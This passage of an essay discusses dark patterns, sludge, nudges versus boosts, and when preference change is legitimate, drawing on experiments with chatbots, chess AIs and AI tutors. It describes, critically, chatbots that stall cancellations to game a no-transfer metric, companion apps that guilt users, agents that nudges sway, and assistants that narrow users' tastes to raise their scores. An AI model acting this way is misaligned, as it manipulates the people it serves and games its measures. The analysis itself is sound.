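The figures in the subscription example are invented, but experiments confirm that design can have effects on this scale. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered Americans an identity theft protection plan. Participants saw a neutral offer, one with mild dark patterns, or one with aggressive dark patterns. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, they believed their own money was at stake. The researchers charged no one and told participants so at the end.

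In slides for California's privacy agency, Strahilevitz (2022) reports that 11% of people accepted the neutral offer, 26% the mild version and 42% the aggressive one. Counting people who abandoned the experiment as refusals lowers the last two figures to 25% and 37%. If the neutral offer shows roughly how many people wanted the plan, about seven in ten of those who accepted the aggressive version would otherwise have said no. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that when dark patterns were present, people's decisions depended on the design rather than the price.

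These people's choices changed, and presumably so did some of their beliefs about what they were agreeing to, but nothing suggests that they came to value identity protection more. The experiment combined several tricks in each version, so the overall rates don't isolate the effect of friction.

The mild version may be more worrying, because it more than doubled acceptance and, as the University of Chicago Law School reports, was less likely to make people angry. A program that tuned a page to raise sales and keep complaints down would tend to produce something like it.

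### Amazon and the "Iliad"

In the best-known case of alleged obstruction, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without proper consent and then making them cancel through a process the company called "Iliad". According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), the FTC described it as a confusing, time-consuming series of steps designed to suppress cancellations. In company records from the case, an employee described the drive for subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world".

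Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion. It said that it had always followed the law and worked hard to make cancelling simple, as PBS reports in *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*. Because the case was settled, the FTC's account of why Amazon built the process that way remains an allegation.

The FTC could argue about Amazon's intentions because it had the company's internal records, which customers never see. The remedy doesn't depend on those intentions. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the terms require cancelling to be simple and to use the same medium and method as signing up, which anyone with a Prime account can check.

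### Chatbots between the customer and a human

A customer-service chatbot can remove a good deal of sludge. It answers at midnight, without a queue, and can find a cancellation page that a customer would never have found alone. But it can also become the longest step in the process, even if nobody planned that.

Suppose a company scores its chatbot by the share of conversations that end without a transfer to staff. Suppose also that, out of every 100 customers, version A helps 60 and transfers 40, while version B helps 50, transfers 15, and wears out 35, who close the window. Version A scores 60% and version B scores 85%. A program that picks the higher score will choose the version that helps fewer people, because the score counts customers who gave up the same as customers who got what they wanted. Measuring satisfaction by watch time has the same fault.

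Chatbots also remove a limit on stalling. A company that uses staff to talk customers out of leaving must pay wages for every extra minute, while a chatbot's extra minute costs very little. The chatbot can therefore keep asking what went wrong for as long as the customer will answer. It can also combine delay with pressure, as the companion apps did when they answered users' goodbyes with appeals to guilt.

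Auditing a customer service chatbot is harder than auditing a series of screens, because a count of clicks might record a whole conversation as one click, and no two customers have the same conversation. Mills and colleagues already doubted whether anyone can consistently audit services that adapt to each user. Auditors could instead give the chatbot many scripted requests, such as "cancel my subscription" or "I want to speak to a person", and record how many turns each takes and how many fail. The company could also ask real customers a week later whether their problem was solved. If many of the conversations it had counted as successes ended because the customer gave up, that is evidence of sludge, and a proposed legal right to reach a human would address only part of it.

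### Assistants that do the paperwork

AI can also help the customer. An assistant that can operate a web browser could find the cancellation page, fill in the questionnaire, refuse the offers and wait for the agent while the woman does something else. It could also apply for a benefit or draft a complaint about a faulty washing machine.

People overestimate how much friction they will overcome. In a 2014 experiment, Joshua Tasoff and Robert Letzler gave people a form they could send in within 30 days to receive a payment. Participants put their chances of doing it at about 80%, but only 31% did. Reminders didn't help, and neither did telling people how few others had managed it. Removing a page that they had to print and sign raised the rate to about 54%. An AI assistant could help a great deal, because it could handle nearly all the steps for the user without waiting for the company to simplify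 anything.

Some organisations use friction to ration what they offer, assuming that people who really need a benefit will put up with a long form. Sunstein (2019) finds that defences of sludge are usually more attractive in principle than in practice. AI assistants weaken this defence further, because once software fills in the form, finishing it no longer shows how much someone needs the benefit. An office that used long forms to limit claims may then receive more than it can handle, and will have to find a better way to check eligibility.

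*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, which Manuel Cherep and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026, describes a weakness in this remedy. The researchers gave leading language models a decision task designed for people. Sometimes the task included a default, a suggestion or highlighted information, and sometimes a nudge derived from a model of how people choose. The language models responded far more strongly than people did, even to weak cues, and their choices improved in some cases and worsened in others.

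The models also gathered information badly, sometimes paying too much for it and sometimes failing to use what they had. Asking them to reason step by step or showing them examples of human choices didn't reliably help. Some recent reasoning models came closer to human levels of sensitivity, but they did so inconsistently and required a lot of computing.

So an assistant that never gets bored may still accept "Pause my membership (recommended)" when its user wanted to cancel. The risk is probably greatest when the user leaves it some discretion. A highlighted button is less likely to sway an assistant told to "Cancel this today and show me the confirmation" than one told to "sort out my subscriptions". This is an inference, since Cherep and colleagues tested a general decision task rather than cancellation pages. Their results should still worry anyone who expects assistants to make dark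 patterns obsolete, because a company can test thousands of page designs on the same model its customers use, and a design that steers one copy may well steer most of the others.

### Friction that helps

Removing all friction would also be a mistake. The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit points out that nobody should be able to delete every file on a computer with one click. People sometimes choose friction for themselves. Newall recalls Thaler's early work on Christmas clubs, savings accounts that pay no interest and lock the money until December. They appeal to people who know they would otherwise spend it. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment set limits on their own apps.

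Friction is helpful if the person it slows down would choose to keep it when asked at a calm moment, knowing its drawbacks and what it prevents. An audit can gather evidence by asking people who turned back at a step whether they are glad they did. If the step is protective, most of them should be. In the invented figures, all ten people who stopped at the confirmation screen were glad, but only ten of the 150 who stopped while looking for the cancellation page were. The auditor should ask soon afterward, and preferably beforehand too, because someone who has used an app for another three months may be glad she stayed only because the habit has grown.

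A day's pause before a large purchase in a game would often be justified, because it is a small inconvenience if the player still wants the item tomorrow and it protects her from an impulse she may regret. Mills and colleagues found that TikTok and Instagram wait before deleting an account, which could save someone's photographs after a quarrel. But if a paid service kept charging during the wait, the pause would mainly protect its revenue. Mills and colleagues also cite research on gambling sites that processed withdrawals more slowly than deposits, which gives gamblers time to lose their winnings. A delay before deposits would instead give them time to reconsider.

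The test doesn't cover friction that protects other people. Fraudsters would prefer to skip identity checks, and some gun buyers would prefer to skip the waiting period. In such cases, the designer has to weigh the burden on everyone who goes through the step against the harm it prevents, and use the least burdensome step that works.

A reminder to take a break is clearly acceptable friction when a viewer has set it for eleven o'clock herself and can dismiss it with one tap. If the app interrupted every viewer every ten minutes, most would want to turn the reminder off. Hiding the off switch five screens deep would make the reminder sludge, even if the company thought the breaks were healthy.

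## Should AI systems steer choices or strengthen judgement?

A break reminder that a viewer sets for herself is easy to defend. A company has a harder decision when it wants to help users who have given it no instructions. It could nudge them towards the choices it expects them to be glad of, or boost their ability to choose, then accept whatever they do.

### The argument that some influence is unavoidable

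Susser's *Invisible Influence* (2019) summarises the view of decision-making behind the case for nudging. People make most decisions quickly and without much conscious thought. They rely on whatever examples come to mind, copy their friends and take what is in front of them. The way options are arranged therefore affects what they choose, and somebody has to arrange them. A canteen manager, for example, must put something at eye level. If she can't avoid influencing her customers, the argument goes, she may as well influence them towards food they will be glad they ate.

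The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation answers this with the example of a crowded subway. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle any of them to shove. Similarly, every canteen layout has some effect, but that doesn't entitle the manager to pick one for its effect. She could arrange the food alphabetically, or in whatever order keeps the queue moving.

The reply only partly succeeds. A passenger can avoid shoving, but a manager who knows that crisps sell better at eye level can't arrange the shelves without foreseeing the effect. If she shelves products alphabetically and the crisps end up at eye level, she has accepted that effect. So it seems too strict to forbid her to think about the effects. The reply does still show that she has to defend her method. If the layout works only because customers aren't paying attention, she can't excuse that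 by pointing out that every layout has some effect.

The argument from unavoidability also applies to a smaller share of the design choices in an app than in a canteen. The video app's designers have to choose what happens when an episode ends, but they don't have to send the woman with the eleven o'clock rule a notification at two minutes to eleven. They therefore need another justification for sending it.

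### Nudges that adapt to each person

Susser asks what would follow if the canteen were arranged differently for every person who walked in. Websites and apps can already do this by changing which options a person sees, their order and their wording from one visit to the next. Karen Yeung uses the term hypernudge for a nudge that software tailors to one person and keeps adjusting based on that person's responses. Susser calls the changing arrangement of options an adaptive choice architecture.

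One of his examples is the fitness app Garmin Connect. When it detected that a user had walked less than usual, it showed her a graph of the drop next to a list of "10 Healthy Work Habits". One item on the list was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme, made to look like the other items. The app offered the programme just when the user had a reason to worry about her health.

Defenders of nudges usually accept that people should be able to see what is influencing them and avoid it easily. Whether a nudge tailored this much is still acceptable depends on whether it meets both conditions.

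Susser thinks adaptive systems fail the first condition because people stop noticing any tool they use well. He borrows the philosopher Martin Heidegger's example of a carpenter, who attends to the nail and thinks about the hammer only when it fails. Someone absorbed in a feed likewise sees the posts and forgets the program that chose them. But customers don't usually think about canteen shelves either, so inattention doesn't set the adaptive version apart. A more important difference is that any customer, journalist or health inspector who looks at the shelf can see where the fruit is. A person looking closely at a personalised screen still can't see what other people got, or what she would have got if she had slept better, so she can't tell how the app is steering her.

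An adaptive system can also undermine the second condition by repeating its prompts. Each prompt is easy to avoid, because closing it takes one tap, but avoiding all of an evening's prompts is harder. Suppose each prompt to keep watching has a one in ten chance of working on the woman, whatever happened with the earlier ones. If the app shows her one prompt an evening, she resists it on 90% of evenings. If it shows her ten, she resists all of them on only 35% of evenings (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If tailoring raises each prompt's chance to one in five, that figure falls to 11%.

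Tailoring also makes prompts harder to avoid in a more direct way. A program that keeps whatever works best on a particular person in effect selects the prompts she finds hardest to resist. A fixed layout may also be hard for some customers to resist, but nobody chose it for each of them for that reason.

An adaptive nudge can still be a nudge, but only if the person can find out that it adapts to her and for what purpose, and can turn off the tailoring as easily as she can close a single prompt. Suppose the woman asks the app to help her stop using her tablet at eleven. The app detects that she ignores an on-screen clock but puts the tablet down when the picture dims, so it dims the picture. She knows what it is doing and can cancel it. This is probably better for her than the clock the app would otherwise show everyone.

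Susser asks more of designers. He wants them to interrupt a smooth experience sometimes so that users notice the system, and he wants companies to disclose what their adaptive designs are for and how they work. He also wants a strict duty of care that requires designers to build systems that advance users' interests "beyond any doubt". He bases this duty on Robert Goodin's principle that a person whose choices can harm someone's interests has a special responsibility to protect those interests. The principle is persuasive, but few products could meet a standard of no doubt. Susser also leaves open whether hidden influence would still be wrong if it met that standard.

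### Choice engines

Sunstein is more hopeful about personalisation. He has defended "choice engines", programs that work out what a person needs, compare the options and recommend one. His main reason is that people differ, so a single default will suit some of them badly.

Suppose one fridge costs £300 and uses £90 of electricity a year, while another costs £450 and uses £50. Over ten years the first costs £1,200 and the second £950. Shoppers who look only at the price tag will choose the first without realising that it costs more over time, and a default that favoured the efficient one would help most of them. But someone who will move out in two years and leave the fridge behind would pay £480 for the first and £550 for the second. A choice engine that asked how long she was staying could advise her differently from a neighbour who was staying longer, and both would be better off.

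This is a strong argument for tailoring, and it doesn't depend on anyone's inattention. The engine gives the shopper a calculation she hadn't done, and if it shows its working, she can check it. Its advice is then closer to rational persuasion than to a nudge. If it only puts one fridge at the top of the page, marked "best for you", she has to trust whoever set it up.

Sunstein accepts that self-interested companies could use the same tools to exploit people's ignorance and biases. A shop that earns more on the first fridge already has the information to do so, including the customer's answer about how long she is staying. The software may also make its own mistakes, as Cherep's experiments with easily nudged AI agents suggest. A choice engine deserves most trust when its operator earns the same whatever the customer picks.

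### Boosting and its view of human competence

Even an honest choice engine doesn't make a shopper better at comparing fridges. Supporters of boosting think she could learn, and they accuse nudgers of underestimating her. Herzog and Hertwig trace this pessimism to a change in how psychologists ran experiments. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers often let people practise a task many times with feedback, and concluded that the mind was a fairly good intuitive statistician. From the 1970s, the research behind nudging mostly used written puzzles, with little feedback and no chance to practise, and found many errors. Herzog and Hertwig think Thaler came close to caricature when he wrote in 1994 that mental illusions should be considered the rule.

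They also defend rules of thumb, which pessimists tend to blame for the errors. In business, health care and law, simple rules that ignore part of the information have often predicted at least as well as complicated models, particularly when data were scarce. Such rules are also easy to teach. For example, owners of very small businesses gained more from a few basic rules, such as keeping business and personal money separate, than from a conventional accounting course.

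The argument shows that people can learn to judge well under good conditions, but a video app at midnight provides poor ones. The pleasure of another episode is immediate, while the tiredness comes the next morning and has several possible causes. The app may have changed by then. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), including Herzog, accept in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* that people's rules of thumb work in stable surroundings and may stop working when AI keeps changing those surroundings.

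Because a boost needs the person's cooperation, Herzog and Hertwig require its aim to be transparent, so that anyone who doesn't share it can decline. This is a boost's main moral advantage over a nudge, but the need for cooperation is also a practical weakness, because a nudge such as a default can reach people who are too tired, busy or uninterested to attend a course. Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge that boosts demand effort and motivation and could increase inequality.

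Researchers can check whether an intervention has built a competence by removing it and seeing what people do. Behaviour may revert once a nudge is gone, but a successful boost should leave people able to do something they couldn't do before. However, a habit can also outlast its cause. If an app stopped the woman's episodes at eleven for a year, she might go on stopping at eleven without having learned anything she could use elsewhere. Researchers would therefore also have to give her an unfamiliar app and see whether she looked for its autoplay switch.

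### Bovens's objections to boosting

The philosopher Luc Bovens doubts that boosting is morally superior. *The ethics of boost* (Bovens, 2025) begins with the technique from the sepsis example, replacing percentages with counts of people. Its figures come from a graphic by Mike Pearson, which the statistician David Spiegelhalter has presented. The graphic compares 200 women who go for breast cancer screening with 200 who don't.

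| Out of 200 women | With screening | Without screening |
|---|---|---|
| Have treatment for breast cancer and survive | 12 | 8 |
| Have a cancer that never troubles them, and no treatment | 0 | 3 |
| Die of breast cancer | 3 | 4 |

Screening saves one woman's life, and three others go through treatment they don't need. Of the twelve survivors in the first column, eleven would have survived without screening. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) gives the figures for lives saved and needless treatments in its leaflet, but it declined to publish the graphic. Bovens suspects the NHS feared the graphic would keep women away from screening.

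The NHS estimates that breast screening saves about 1,300 lives a year and leads to about 4,000 needless treatments. If one in ten of the women who now attend stopped going, and their risks were average, about 130 more women would die each year and about 400 would avoid needless treatment. Bovens insists that health officials must tell the truth, but thinks they might "boost a bit less to save a few more lives".

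He doesn't report any measurement of whether the graphic lowers attendance, so the conflict is possible but unproven. A defender of boosting can also deny that lower attendance would be a failure. A woman who understands that screening is three times as likely to lead to needless treatment as to save her life, and decides against it, has done what the boost was meant to enable. Bovens replies that she may still die of the disease. The disagreement is about how much a public body should care about the result when the choice was good by the chooser's own standards, and better statistics can't resolve it.

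Bovens's second objection is that self-nudging blurs the line between nudging and boosting. Supporters of boosting cite an experiment in which families who made their meals 50% longer ate more fruit and vegetables, though Bovens notes that they also drank more sugary drinks. The parent who planned the meals may have gained a skill, but the children were only nudged. If people may nudge themselves by using small plates, they may presumably ask a spouse to do it for them, or choose a restaurant that does. By the same reasoning, Bovens argues, citizens could authorise an elected government to nudge them all, provided the nudges are transparent and easy to resist.

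Each step is plausible, but the authority to nudge weakens along the way. The man can tell his wife to bring back the big plates this evening, while a voter who dislikes a default may have to wait years for an election and then be outvoted. Users of an app have even less control, since they didn't elect the company. Bovens's licence to nudge makes sense for software if the user grants it for a stated purpose and can withdraw it at once. Agreeing to a company's general terms gives much weaker authority, especially when the system will later generate nudges that nobody had thought of when the user agreed.

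Bovens's last objection is that academics invented terms such as nudge, boost, "budge" and "shove" partly as marketing, and that a policy is not morally better for fitting one of them. This seems right, since a boost such as training people to set their own viewing limits can be useless, and a nudge such as setting a default can be kind. But the terms are useful when they prompt a specific question, such as what a person will be able to do after the company withdraws its help.

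### The charge that both distract from reform

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein object to both nudges and boosts. As Bovens reports, they distinguish the "i-frame", policies that work on individuals one at a time, from the "s-frame", changes to the system people live in, such as taxes, bans and public spending. They argue that i-frame policies usually have modest effects. They also think these policies crowd out bigger reforms, because politicians and business leaders like to make individuals responsible for problems that would be costly to fix in other ways.

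Bovens gives two examples. A campaign for longer family meals may draw attention away from neighbourhoods where nobody sells fresh food, and an app that helps parents who are anxious about maths may draw attention away from unequal school funding.

The same thing could happen in technology. A company could offer its users a course in digital self-control while keeping the autoplay that makes the course necessary. If the course served as an argument against regulating autoplay, users might have been better off without the course. How often that happens depends on politics and can't be inferred from the modest effects of nudges. People can also take a course while a law is still being debated. Herzog and Hertwig present boosting as a first response that complements slower, systemic changes, and they warn against placing all the responsibility on individuals.

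### Warnings and answers in chess

AI systems can steer choices or strengthen judgement, sometimes with only a small difference in design. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment in which Stefanos Poulidis and three colleagues compared two kinds of help. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 titled masters, played full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments (an action signal). In others, it told them at the same moments that the decision was important and left them to find the move (an attention signal). In the rest, they had no help.

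Players did better with either action signals or attention signals than with no help. Action signals improved the immediate move more, but players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the following moves, which they played without help. One participant said of the action signals, "I got lazy and just trusted". Attention signals made players slow down and think, and they played the following moves better too.

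Laziness may not be the whole explanation, because a strong move can lead to a position that only a strong player can handle. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that a computer's best move assumes perfect play afterwards, which people may not manage. Suppose a move would win nine games in ten for a grandmaster but only four in ten for a club player, who would win six in ten with a duller move. A good assistant should suggest the duller move to the club player. If unfamiliar positions cause the later mistakes, an assistant could keep giving answers but choose ones its user can follow up, whereas it should give fewer answers if the cause is users making less effort.

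Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone, while weaker players gained less from a warning alone. A beginner may know that a moment is critical but not what to do. A pilot about to collide with another aircraft also needs an instruction, even if she might learn a lot from working it out herself.

These effects lasted only for the next few moves of the same game, so they can't show whether either signal changed anyone's ability. A longer experiment comes closer. The project page *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes how Poulidis and two colleagues followed more than 200 chess-club students through twelve weeks of training on an app. All the students had their usual coaching and got automatic alerts at important positions, with an explanation after they had moved. The researchers randomly assigned students to two groups, only one of which had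 a button that showed the best move.

Students without the button improved by 64% over the training, and students with it by 30%. Using the button harmed learning most on problems that were hard for students but within their reach. Students with the button also finished fewer training games and felt less sense of accomplishment. They asked for more help as the weeks passed, even though they recognised the risk of relying on it too much.

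The group with less freedom learned more than twice as much, so giving people more options doesn't always strengthen their judgement. The restriction was easy to justify because the students had come to learn chess. Someone who only wanted to win a game that evening might reasonably have wanted the button. The experiment shows that the wrong kind of help can leave a person with less skill after training than a different kind would have. But it had no group that trained without AI, so it doesn't show that the alerts taught students more than coaching alone would have.

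### AI tutors and what students remember

Hints look less promising in school experiments. The Conversation reports that high-school students who revised mathematics with ChatGPT did worse than students who revised without it. A tutor version that offered hints didn't improve their performance either, and it left them overconfident. So a safeguard may stop students from copying answers without teaching them anything extra. Unlike hints, the chess alerts gave no clue about the solution, which might explain why students who had only the alerts did better than those who could get answers. But the two experiments measured different things in different subjects, and a direct comparison would need worksheets from the same pupils working with alerts, hints and answers.

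The loss can also continue after the studying ends. *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which students who used AI to study new material tended to remember less of it weeks later. The AI sped up early learning, so students who judged it by their initial progress would have rated it highly.

When people can choose what help they get, they also tend to choose the wrong help. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert examined records of 52,000 players on an online chess platform. Players were far more likely to ask the AI about games that had gone well than about games that had gone badly. Yet feedback on failures improved their later play, while feedback on successes made it worse. Players decided when to ask, so differences in motivation may account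 for some of these results. Better players asked for feedback more often, which fits the worry that learning tools mostly help people who are already ahead.

### Conversations about using social media less

An AI can also try to strengthen someone's resolve. *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,719 British and American social media users. On average, they spent 190 minutes a day on social media and wanted to spend 104. Each had one conversation of about 14 minutes with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

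Two of the chatbots, Change Talk and Decisional Balance, used motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the interviewer draws out a person's own reasons for changing. If someone rated the importance of cutting down on social media at 5 out of 10, both asked why the rating wasn't lower. Change Talk steered people away from reasons to carry on as before. Decisional Balance also asked why the rating wasn't higher, and gave both sides equal weight. A third chatbot used direct persuasion, presenting research on the harms of social media, arguing back, and pressing people to commit to a rule. The control group talked about their daily routines.

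| Conversation | Motivation to cut down, same day | Motivation, two weeks later | Reported daily use, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Talk | +0.52 standard deviations | +0.15 | 11 minutes less |
| Decisional Balance | +0.21 | +0.07, too small to distinguish from chance | 12 minutes less |
| Direct persuasion | +0.43 | +0.16 | 24 minutes less |

All figures are relative to the control group, and the 11-minute reduction is statistically weak. Direct persuasion reduced people's reported use the most, although psychologists have often warned that telling people what to do makes them resist. It did leave people feeling more irritated and pressured. Chopra and colleagues think it had the largest effect because it pushed people into concrete plans. People in that group were the most likely to adopt technical measures such as app blockers and changed phone settings.

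Their reported use also moved closer to what they had wanted before the conversation. The share of people within 20 minutes of their original ideal was 8.2 percentage points higher than in the control group. Although the chatbot told people what to do, it helped them do something most of them already wanted to do.

Change Talk had the largest effect on beliefs. It raised the perceived downsides of social media by 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for direct persuasion, and part of the Change Talk effect remained two weeks later. Participants in the Change Talk group were also willing to pay 82 cents more for a year of an app blocker than the control group, which averaged $3. They gave their own reasons, but the chatbot determined which ones they dwelt on. Participants in the Decisional Balance group, who went over both sides, ended with a slightly more favourable view of social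 media than the control group and still cut their use about as much as the Change Talk group. Decisional Balance therefore looks like the fairer way to get the same modest reduction in use.

The experiment's closest measure of preference was the amount of time people ideally wanted to spend. It fell by seven or eight minutes a day after Change Talk and direct persuasion, but the researchers report this only for the day of the conversation. Actual use stayed lower for two weeks after people stopped using the chatbot. Some of that reduction may have depended on blockers and settings that were still running, in which case people had changed their surroundings and might return to their old habits if the blockers and settings were removed.

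The time figures are also self-reported. Among iPhone users, 444 uploaded valid screenshots of their recorded screen time, which agreed well with their reports. This suggests that the reports identified the heavy users correctly, but it doesn't by itself rule out that people who had just promised a chatbot to cut down understated their use by a few minutes.

### Learning to notice when an assistant is taking over

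In these experiments, some chess skill remained after twelve weeks of training, and a single conversation was associated with lower reported social media use for two weeks. Students who had studied with AI still remembered less when tested weeks later. None of the experiments taught people a general ability to tell when to rely on an AI and when to think for themselves.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose a way to do this. They worry about what they call drift, a gradual and often unnoticed change in what someone believes or does over many conversations. A person tends to ask questions that reflect what she already thinks. The assistant adapts to her and tends to agree, so she asks narrower questions and becomes surer of the answers without learning anything new. Correcting false statements wouldn't fully solve this, because drift can happen even when every answer is accurate.

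Their remedy is to train metacognition, meaning people's ability to monitor and control their own thinking, at four points:

- Before a conversation, the user decides what role the assistant has, such as a tool or an adviser, and whether a mistake would be costly.
- During it, she checks why she feels confident, for example by asking for the strongest counterargument.
- Over many conversations, she watches for signs of drift. If she keeps rephrasing the same question, she takes that as a cue to stop or to ask for alternatives.
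- Before acting, she checks the advice with an independent source, and waits a while if the stakes are high.

Suppose the woman with the eleven o'clock rule has asked an assistant four times, in slightly different words, whether her sister is being unreasonable. Under the third rule, she should stop asking, and under the fourth, she should talk to someone who knows them both before she sends an angry message.

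The rules are sensible and would work with any assistant. But they are hardest to follow when people feel sure of an answer and so see little reason to check it. The assistant could prompt users to follow the rules, for example by suggesting a break after the fourth rephrasing. These prompts would be nudges, though, and users might stop checking when the prompts stopped. A trial of the proposal should therefore teach people the rules with prompts, switch the prompts off, and test a month later whether they still check advice when using an assistant that is new to them.

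## Which changes of preference are legitimate?

Someone who notices that an app is changing what she wants still has to decide whether she objects to the change. Suppose the woman with the eleven o'clock rule really has come to prefer late nights, and still prefers them now that autoplay is gone. Philosophers have proposed several tests for whether such a change is legitimate, and AI researchers have started to build on them.

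### If only satisfaction counts

The simplest position is that it doesn't matter where a preference came from. What matters is whether people get what they want, and she now wants late episodes and gets them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, points out that expected utility theory, the standard mathematics of rational choice, describes how to act on preferences and requires them to be consistent, but offers no guidance on where they should come from.

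A good argument supports this position. Every preference has outside causes, such as a parent, a first job or the records an older sister played. If an outside cause were enough to make a preference illegitimate, nobody would have a legitimate one. And anyone who sorts the good causes from the bad substitutes her own judgement for that of the person who holds the preference.

A system can raise satisfaction by giving people what they want or by getting them to want something easier to supply. Nora Ammann, in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, imagines an AI assistant that improves its performance by narrowing its user's tastes until he always asks for burger and fries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar incentive in a system that adds up its scores across different kinds of request. Suppose an assistant scores 9 for each recipe request and 4 for each career question.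 With five of each, its total is 65. If it gets the user to bring nine recipe requests and one career question instead, its total rises to 85, though it is no better at either task.

A defender can fairly reply that the man's earlier wish to eat adventurously was also a preference, and that the assistant frustrated it. But then the defender can no longer consider only how satisfied he is today, and needs a way to weigh a person's earlier wishes against later ones. The next section discusses how to do this.

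### A better life by another standard

Other people judge a change of preference by whether it improves someone's life, measured by things that are good for her whether or not she wants them, such as health, knowledge and friendship. By that standard, the woman's new taste is bad if it leaves her ill and exhausted, however content she is.

People generally accept some attempts to change preferences in education and public health. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) observes that health services treat the desire to smoke as something they may try to change, and that a tradition going back to Aristotle holds that moral education should shape desires through habit. A teacher who gets a child to enjoy reading has changed the child's preferences without asking, and hardly anyone objects.

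Reasonable people disagree about what makes a life good, and a company that acted on its own answer would impose it on everyone else. Judging a change only by whether the new preference is better for people also places no limit on methods. If opera is better for people than game shows, this standard would seem to favour adding a drug to the water supply to give everyone a taste for opera. Most people would object to that even if they loved opera themselves, so they must care about how a preference changes as well as what it changes to.

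### Endorsement on reflection

Applied to preference change, Harry Frankfurt's account makes legitimacy depend on the person's own view of her new desire. In a 1971 paper, he compared a drug addict who hates his craving with one who is happy to have it. The second addict's craving is his own in a way the first's is not, because he wants to be moved by it. Frankfurt later wrote of a person identifying wholeheartedly with a desire. On this account, the woman's new taste is legitimate if she endorses it on reflection, but not if she enjoys it and wishes she didn't.

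But an influence can produce the endorsement along with the preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and counts her own interests as less important than his. She has no mixed feelings about this, so, as Andrea Westlund points out, she seems to pass Frankfurt's test. Many feminist philosophers resist that conclusion because the same social expectations that make women defer can also make them approve of deferring.

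Software could exploit the same gap. Ashton and Franklin want recommender systems to respect people's meta-preferences, but they concede that a system could change the meta-preferences first, so that the change it was aiming for would then comply with them. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a system could shift them. If a year of the video app's programmes persuaded the woman that people who go to bed at eleven are dull, she would endorse her late nights, but the app would be as responsible for that endorsement as for the late nights.

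This is also a problem for the nudgers' test, which is whether people are better off "as judged by themselves", because the test doesn't specify whether they should judge before or after the change. Before the change, the woman would have condemned her late nights, and now she approves of them. If only her earlier judgement counts, nobody may lead her to a taste she didn't already want to have. But if we count only her later judgement, any influence passes the test if it changes her enough that she approves of the result.

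One test is to ask what a person would want if she were calm, fully informed and had plenty of time to think. This helps with mistakes and haste, but Franklin and colleagues point out that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences. Choosing them means deciding which of her moods to trust, and she might believe that her truest wishes emerge when she is excited and that she talks herself out of them when she is calm.

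Because of this circularity, a defender of endorsement has to explain why some causes of approval discredit it and others don't. The circularity doesn't show that endorsement is worthless, since everyone's approval has causes, including that of people with excellent judgement.

### How the preference came about

The philosopher John Christman looks for the explanation in the preference's history. Roughly, he holds that a preference is a person's own if she would not reject the process that formed it after learning about that process and reflecting on it. Her reflection must also be free of anything that disables it, such as hypnosis. The woman might be happy with her late nights until she learns how the app's countdown timer led her to them. If she then feels the taste isn't really hers, it fails Christman's test, although it passed Frankfurt's.

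A company could partly apply this test by telling people how it influenced them and asking whether they mind. But an influence can change the values someone reflects with while leaving her ability to reflect intact. A woman whose family raised her to defer might hear the full story of her upbringing and find nothing wrong with it, so Christman's condition rules out hypnosis more easily than it rules out her case.

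The test can also be too strict. A surgeon may be embarrassed to discover that she took up medicine to outdo her brother, yet it would be odd to conclude that her love of the work isn't her own. People's answers may also depend on how the influence is described to them. "The app learned what you enjoy" and "the app learned what keeps you awake" could both be true of the same program.

### Preferences fitted to poor options

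Sometimes the problem lies in the options a person had while her preference was forming. In Jon Elster's example, a fox finds he can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster distinguishes this from learning because the fox changes his mind unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting something he can't have. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, likewise defines adaptive preference formation as an unconscious change made in light of the available options. According to Franklin and colleagues, he thinks such unconscious influences interfere with autonomy because they prevent people from correctly understanding why they want what they want.

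In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Martha Nussbaum (2001) gives the more serious example of Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who stayed with an abusive husband. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She proposes a list of central human capabilities that politics should secure for everyone, and acknowledges that it includes things many women have not wanted for themselves.

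Critics see this as paternalistic. Nussbaum answers that the political goal is to make people able to do the things on the list, while leaving them free not to. For example, a wife must be able to leave her marriage, but nobody will force her to. Nussbaum still grants that her notion of choice emphasises a critical use of reason that doesn't reflect how many people live.

Uma Narayan gives the example of the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these women recognise that seclusion limits their education and mobility, but they value the propriety and social standing it gives them. Narayan would count a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious impairment or outright coercion. Marilyn Friedman adds that even a woman who stays with an abusive partner may have thought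 critically about the alternatives and rejected them.

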